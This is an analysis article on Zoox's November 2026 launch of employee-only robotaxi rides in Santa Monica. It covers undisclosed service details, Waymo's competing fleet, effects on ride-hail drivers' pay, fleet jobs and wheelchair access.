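On 19 November 2026, Zoox announced that its robotaxis were driving on public streets in greater Los Angeles, starting in Santa Monica. The company called the rollout "small and deliberate", according to TrustList's summary of the announcement, *Zoox robotaxis start driving in Los Angeles, beginning in Santa Monica*. For now, only employees and their families and friends may ride. In 2027 Zoox plans to open a Los Angeles waitlist and then start its Explorers programme there. The summary on the Santa Monica Daily Press web page dates the waitlist to 2026, but Hall wrote "next year" in the article.

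Ron Thaniel, Zoox's senior director of policy and regulatory affairs, said that "great transportation starts with trust and transparency" and that the service would add to the ways people in Santa Monica already get around. Oliver Chi, the city manager, praised Zoox's "measured, collaborative approach" and said that the company was listening to residents and that the city expected high standards.

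Chi's welcome contrasts with the city's lawsuit against Waymo, but neither man made a specific commitment that residents could hold Zoox to, such as limits on noise at night or cars queuing in alleys. The city also cannot keep Zoox out, and it stands to earn more than $500,000 a year if the parking talks succeed.

Hall reported that Zoox is supporting two local organisations. Sounds Like LA gives young people free music lessons, and Wise & Healthy Aging runs programmes and services for older adults. The Robot Report noted that in San Francisco, Zoox offered employees of the bakery Tartine, a partner business, the chance to be among its first riders. Hall did not report a similar offer to older people in Santa Monica, though one would give Zoox passengers quite unlike its own staff.

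Zoox also repeated its claim of more than 100 safety innovations and, as Hall reported, now presents them as unique to its vehicle. But one of them includes anti-lock braking, which most new cars have.

### Test driving since April 2025

Zoox announced its Los Angeles test fleet on 8 April 2025. It told Smart Cities Dive on 29 April that the cars would start arriving that week, in a limited area and with human drivers. At first the drivers steered the Highlanders themselves while the sensors gathered map data, according to Engadget's *Amazon’s Zoox starts testing its robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2025). Electrek (2025) reported that Zoox planned to let the software drive starting that summer.

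Zoox began testing the cars around Hollywood and had brought them to Santa Monica by February 2026, when an SUV hit one there. It had therefore been testing its software in the city for at least nine months before the robotaxi carried anyone. The company told Hall that it had used the testing period to map the area, expand its geofence and learn how people drive on coastal roads and dense city streets.

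Zoox also studied the weather, which could matter more in Santa Monica than inland because fog is common on this coast. The robotaxi's operational design domain in Foster City and San Francisco excluded thick fog. The Highlanders have now driven in the region through every season, so Zoox should have a fair idea of how often fog would stop the service.

Mapping continues after the launch. Rahul Jain, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Business Journal that streets "need to be remapped over and over again" for cars that rely on high-definition maps. He also thought launching in small areas was sensible, because the cars have to learn about features such as cycle paths and bus-only roads. A map of a small area is also easier to keep up to date.

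### What Zoox has not disclosed

TrustList pointed out that Zoox gave no fleet size, map or date for public rides. TrustList's account and Hall's also leave out the hours of service and the location of the charging depot.

| Missing fact | Nearest public information |
|---|---|
| Number of cars | 105 robotaxis across all Zoox's cities in July 2026 |
| Service area | Santa Monica, without a map or list of neighbourhoods |
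| Hours | 6 a.m. to 3 a.m. in Las Vegas |
| Depot | Talks about parking up to 150 cars at city facilities |
| First public rides | A waitlist in 2027, followed by the Explorers programme |
| First fares | Commercial service planned for 2027, with no month |

Zoox was more specific about Atlanta, where it launched the same month. CBS News reported that the company named Atlantic Station, Woodward and Home Park as the starting neighbourhoods.

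Zoox may later have to publish a map of the Santa Monica area, because NHTSA's Part 555 exemption requires maps. If the rides rely on a newer demonstration exemption instead, the boundary could stay secret, as the approved routes did in 2025.

The start date for paid rides is equally vague, and Technopolis News gave only the year. Zoox's website lists Los Angeles among ten more cities where it plans paid rides, along with Seattle, Dallas, Houston and San Diego, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*. All of these cities would need cars from the same factory, so an early date for any one of them is less certain.

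Zoox has some reason to keep its depot secret, since residents blocked Waymo's cars on Broadway, but less reason to withhold the map and hours, which anyone could roughly work out by watching the streets. Publishing them would be an easy way to act on Thaniel's promise of transparency.

The state may publish the first independent figures. Zoox files quarterly reports with the CPUC on its driverless passenger trips, and the data for July to September 2026 were public by 25 November. On the same schedule, figures covering the first weeks in Santa Monica would appear in late February 2027. The public version of Waymo's latest filing hides the number of trips in each neighbourhood, so Zoox's figures may not show Santa Monica separately.

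### What employee rides can test

Carrying passengers, even colleagues, shows whether the robotaxi can find a legal place to stop, whether riders can find the car, and how far they have to walk. Driving a Highlander past a hotel entrance doesn't show this, because the car doesn't have to stop for a passenger. Carrying passengers also tests the dispatch software, which assigns a car to each request and determines where idle cars should wait.

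The first rides are also a useful test of remote assistance, because requests for help are common. Waymo refused to tell Senator Markey how often its assistants step in, but CPUC data now partly show this. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 4.9 assistance stops per 1,000 miles for July to September, or about four per 100 rides.

If Zoox runs ten cars in Santa Monica and each covers 80 miles a day, roughly the average across its whole fleet in the summer, they would drive 72,000 miles in three months. At Waymo's rate, they would stop for assistance about 350 times, enough to show which junctions and kerbs cause the most trouble.

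We would learn almost nothing about serious crashes from the same 72,000 miles. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in that quarter, including even minor contact. At that rate, Zoox's ten cars would average less than one collision in three months. Average human drivers on city streets would have about a 90% chance of covering the distance without an injury crash, so a clean record in Santa Monica this winter would be weak evidence that Zoox drives better than they do. A record with no injury crashes starts to be meaningful evidence at 2 million miles, which ten cars would need almost seven years to cover.

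Employees are also unusual passengers because they know how the car works and have a professional interest in its success. They can describe faults precisely, which makes them good testers, but they are less likely than strangers to slam a door, bring a fifth person or leave a mess. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a Waymo depot worker who had found human faeces in a car. Friends and relatives make the group more varied, but they are still guests of someone at the company.

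These rides cannot measure public demand either, because the riders pay nothing and Zoox chooses them. Even a full schedule would not show how many people in Santa Monica would choose a Zoox over a Waymo at a given price or wait time.

Depot staff can practise charging, cleaning and sending out cars with a small fleet, but a small fleet cannot reproduce the queues that angered people on Broadway, which sometimes involved dozens of cars at once. Neighbours who do not complain about a few Zoox cars may still complain about 150.

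### Waymo's lead in Los Angeles

Waymo had more than 600 cars across over 120 square miles of Los Angeles in October 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Continues To Increase Its Footprint In Los Angeles* (2025). Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes, but Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) relays Bloomberg estimates that it had more than 900 cars there in September 2026, across more than 310 square kilometres (about 120 square miles). The fleet had therefore grown by about half while the area stayed roughly the same, which should have shortened waits.

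Waymo's service area has grown since then. In August the CPUC approved a wider California service that included more of greater Los Angeles (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo announces big CA service expansion across Bay Area, Los Angeles*, 2026). In late October Waymo extended its service down the coast through Manhattan Beach and Redondo Beach to Torrance (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reported in August that all of Waymo's Los Angeles customers could ride in the boxy Ojai. Zoox's robotaxi is still unusual because its seats face each other, but it is no longer the only roomy one in the city.

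Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. The figures Hubbard used don't include a separate total for Los Angeles, but by Bloomberg's estimates the city had about 43% of the cars in Waymo's two main Californian markets. If cars in both markets were equally busy, Los Angeles would account for about 22,000 rides a day. Zoox gave 50,433 driverless rides in all of California between April and June, about as many as Waymo gave in a day in September.

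Waymo's position is less secure than it looks from these totals. It stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Its rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose to about 357,000 in September as its cars gradually returned to the freeways. Hubbard thought the pause might explain the summer dip. If so, the DMV's freeway ban in November could cause another dip.

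Zoox is badly placed to pick up those customers. The average Waymo ride with a passenger in California was 4.25 miles long. Santa Monica covers about eight square miles, and a square of that size is only four miles from corner to corner. Many ordinary robotaxi trips would therefore begin or end outside the city, and Zoox cannot offer them until it expands its service area.

Waymo's expansion also seems to have increased the share of miles its cars drive without a passenger. That share rose to 47.9% between July and September, from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggested that the fleet had grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing new areas. Zoox's early cars in Santa Monica will probably also drive empty much of the time, because so few people can request one.

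In a survey by the USC Schaeffer Center, 5% of Los Angeles County residents had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the past year, compared with about 28% who had used one with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft. The driverless users were mostly younger and better educated, and many residents doubted that the cars were safe. Zoox may therefore find more new customers among people who have never taken a robotaxi than among those who already use Waymo.

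### Other companies on the way

Tesla is a smaller threat in Los Angeles for now, because in October 2026 it still lacked the California permits for a driverless service.

Uber may bring in competition sooner. It plans to launch robotaxis with the chipmaker NVIDIA in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027, according to Uber news that accompanied the announcement of its partnership with Zoox. NVIDIA will supply the driving software, and carmakers will supply the vehicles.

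Zoox expects to join Uber's app in Los Angeles around then. The app could bring Zoox many customers, but it could also offer them rivals' cars, since Uber has more than 30 partners in driverless vehicles and delivery robots. Zoox will keep its own app in the city, which gives it some protection from that competition.

### How robotaxis affect ride-hail drivers

Most of the evidence on drivers' pay comes from Gridwise, a company that analyses ride-hail drivers' trips and earnings. The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers, published some of Gridwise's figures in 2025. Gridwise Analytics (2026) later reported on five cities that had robotaxis: Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The figures below are changes from a year earlier.

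| Measure | Cities with robotaxis | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay (2025 figures) | Down 3.8% to 6.9% in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix | Up 1.0% in markets without robotaxis |
| Trips per hour (2026 report) | Down 5.32% overall and nearly 10% in Los Angeles | Down 2.56% nationwide |
| Hourly gross pay (2026 report) | Down in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco | Up about 2% nationwide |

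Quartz reported that drivers earned slightly more per ride but completed fewer rides, so they had to work longer for the same income. A driver whose hourly pay falls by 6.9% has to work about three hours more to earn what a 40-hour week used to bring in. The bonuses that apps offer to keep drivers on the road fell by more than 64% in Los Angeles and Phoenix.

The trend appears to have continued in 2026. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that Los Angeles drivers have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. The article also used Gridwise's data, so it extends the earlier findings but does not independently confirm them.

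Robotaxis are a plausible cause, since a person who takes a Waymo often would otherwise have taken an Uber. But the comparison between cities cannot prove it. Los Angeles had other troubles in the same period, including protests that reduced even Waymo's ridership in the summer of 2025. Apps can also change their bonuses or sign up more drivers, and either could lower a driver's hourly pay. Gridwise's chief executive, Ryan Green, called the results "signals" and said it was still early.

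The way an app assigns rides may affect drivers as much as the number of robotaxis does. UCLA Anderson Review described a study suggesting that driverless cars in a ride-hailing fleet need not harm drivers, and might benefit them, depending on how the platform assigns rides. For example, an app could send robotaxis on short trips in quiet areas and leave the longer, better-paid trips to human drivers.

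Gridwise's report offers a little support for this idea. Waymo works through Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta, the two cities where hourly gross pay did not fall. However, Quartz reported that base pay, which excludes bonuses, fell in Austin, and some experienced drivers there told researchers they had lost 30% to 40% of their earnings. A union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta also says that Waymo is driving down their pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). Sharing an app with robotaxis evidently does not guarantee drivers protection.

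Organised workers in California have focused on safety and on who regulates the cars. The Teamsters objected to Waymo on safety grounds in 2023, and ride-hail drivers have asked the CPUC to give local leaders more control. Thaniel describes Zoox as an addition to the city's transport, which suggests that the company does not see itself as replacing anyone. That is easier to believe of a few free cars than of a fleet on Uber's app, where each Zoox ride could take one away from a driver.

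Price would decide how many rides move to robotaxis. Gridwise cites projections by S&P Global, a financial information company, that robotaxis will probably need to charge about $1 per mile to make money at scale, compared with about $3.25 for human drivers. S&P expects robotaxis to provide about 10% of American ride-hail trips by 2030 and as many as human drivers around 2041. In September 2026, Zoox's fares in Las Vegas were still slightly higher than standard Uber and Lyft fares. Another study that UCLA Anderson Review described predicts that cheaper driverless cars may not lead to lower prices.

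No one can measure these effects for Zoox in Santa Monica, because its rides are free, closed to the public and probably few. The earnings data for Los Angeles cover the whole metropolitan market, where Waymo was the only large robotaxi service, so they cannot show how Zoox will affect drivers in one small city.

### The jobs that robotaxi fleets create

Robotaxi companies still need people to clean, charge and repair cars, recover stranded ones and answer requests for help. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes research finding that robotaxis move work into different roles. Former Lyft drivers have taken some of these jobs, cleaning and servicing Waymo's cars, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026).

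A given number of rides probably supports far fewer of these jobs than driving jobs. Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times between July and September, or about 1,800 times a day. Even if each stop took an assistant five minutes, the work would fill only about 18 eight-hour shifts a day. Drivers completing two rides an hour would need about 2,800 shifts to provide Waymo's roughly 44,000 daily rides. Waymo needs more assistants than that to cover busy periods and requests where the car keeps moving, and it needs many more people in its depots, but these additions would have to fill more than 2,700 shifts a day to close the gap.

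Zoox looks like the opposite case today. It had over 3,000 employees in March 2026, according to Zoox (2026), and a little over 100 robotaxis by the summer, or nearly 30 people per car. Many of them design or build the vehicle rather than run the taxi service. If Zoox reaches its goal of building 10,000 cars a year, it will need far fewer people per car to make a profit. Few of its jobs need to be in Santa Monica, apart from cleaning, charging and recovering cars.

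### Wheelchair users

Chi named accessibility as one of the city's priorities, but neither he nor Thaniel described a service for wheelchair users. According to Zoox's rider manual, the best guide available, passengers put a folded wheelchair on the cabin floor.

A wheelchair user who can move to a bench seat, and whose chair folds, should be able to ride once Zoox admits the public. They may need a companion, because there is no driver to fold the chair and lift it in. Zoox may also drop passengers a short walk from their destination, and a high kerb or steep slope on the way can be a serious obstacle for wheelchair users.

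People who have to stay in their wheelchair, or who use a heavy powered one that does not fold, should not count on using the robotaxi. They would need a vehicle with a ramp or lift and a way to secure the chair. Zoox could send a separate accessible vehicle with a driver, but they should ask the company before relying on the service.

Zoox could find some of these problems during the employee phase by inviting wheelchair users among its staff and their families and friends to ride. They could test whether the app shows a step-free route from the drop-off point and whether a person can stow a chair alone. If none take part, the first wheelchair users to try the service in Santa Monica will be members of the public.
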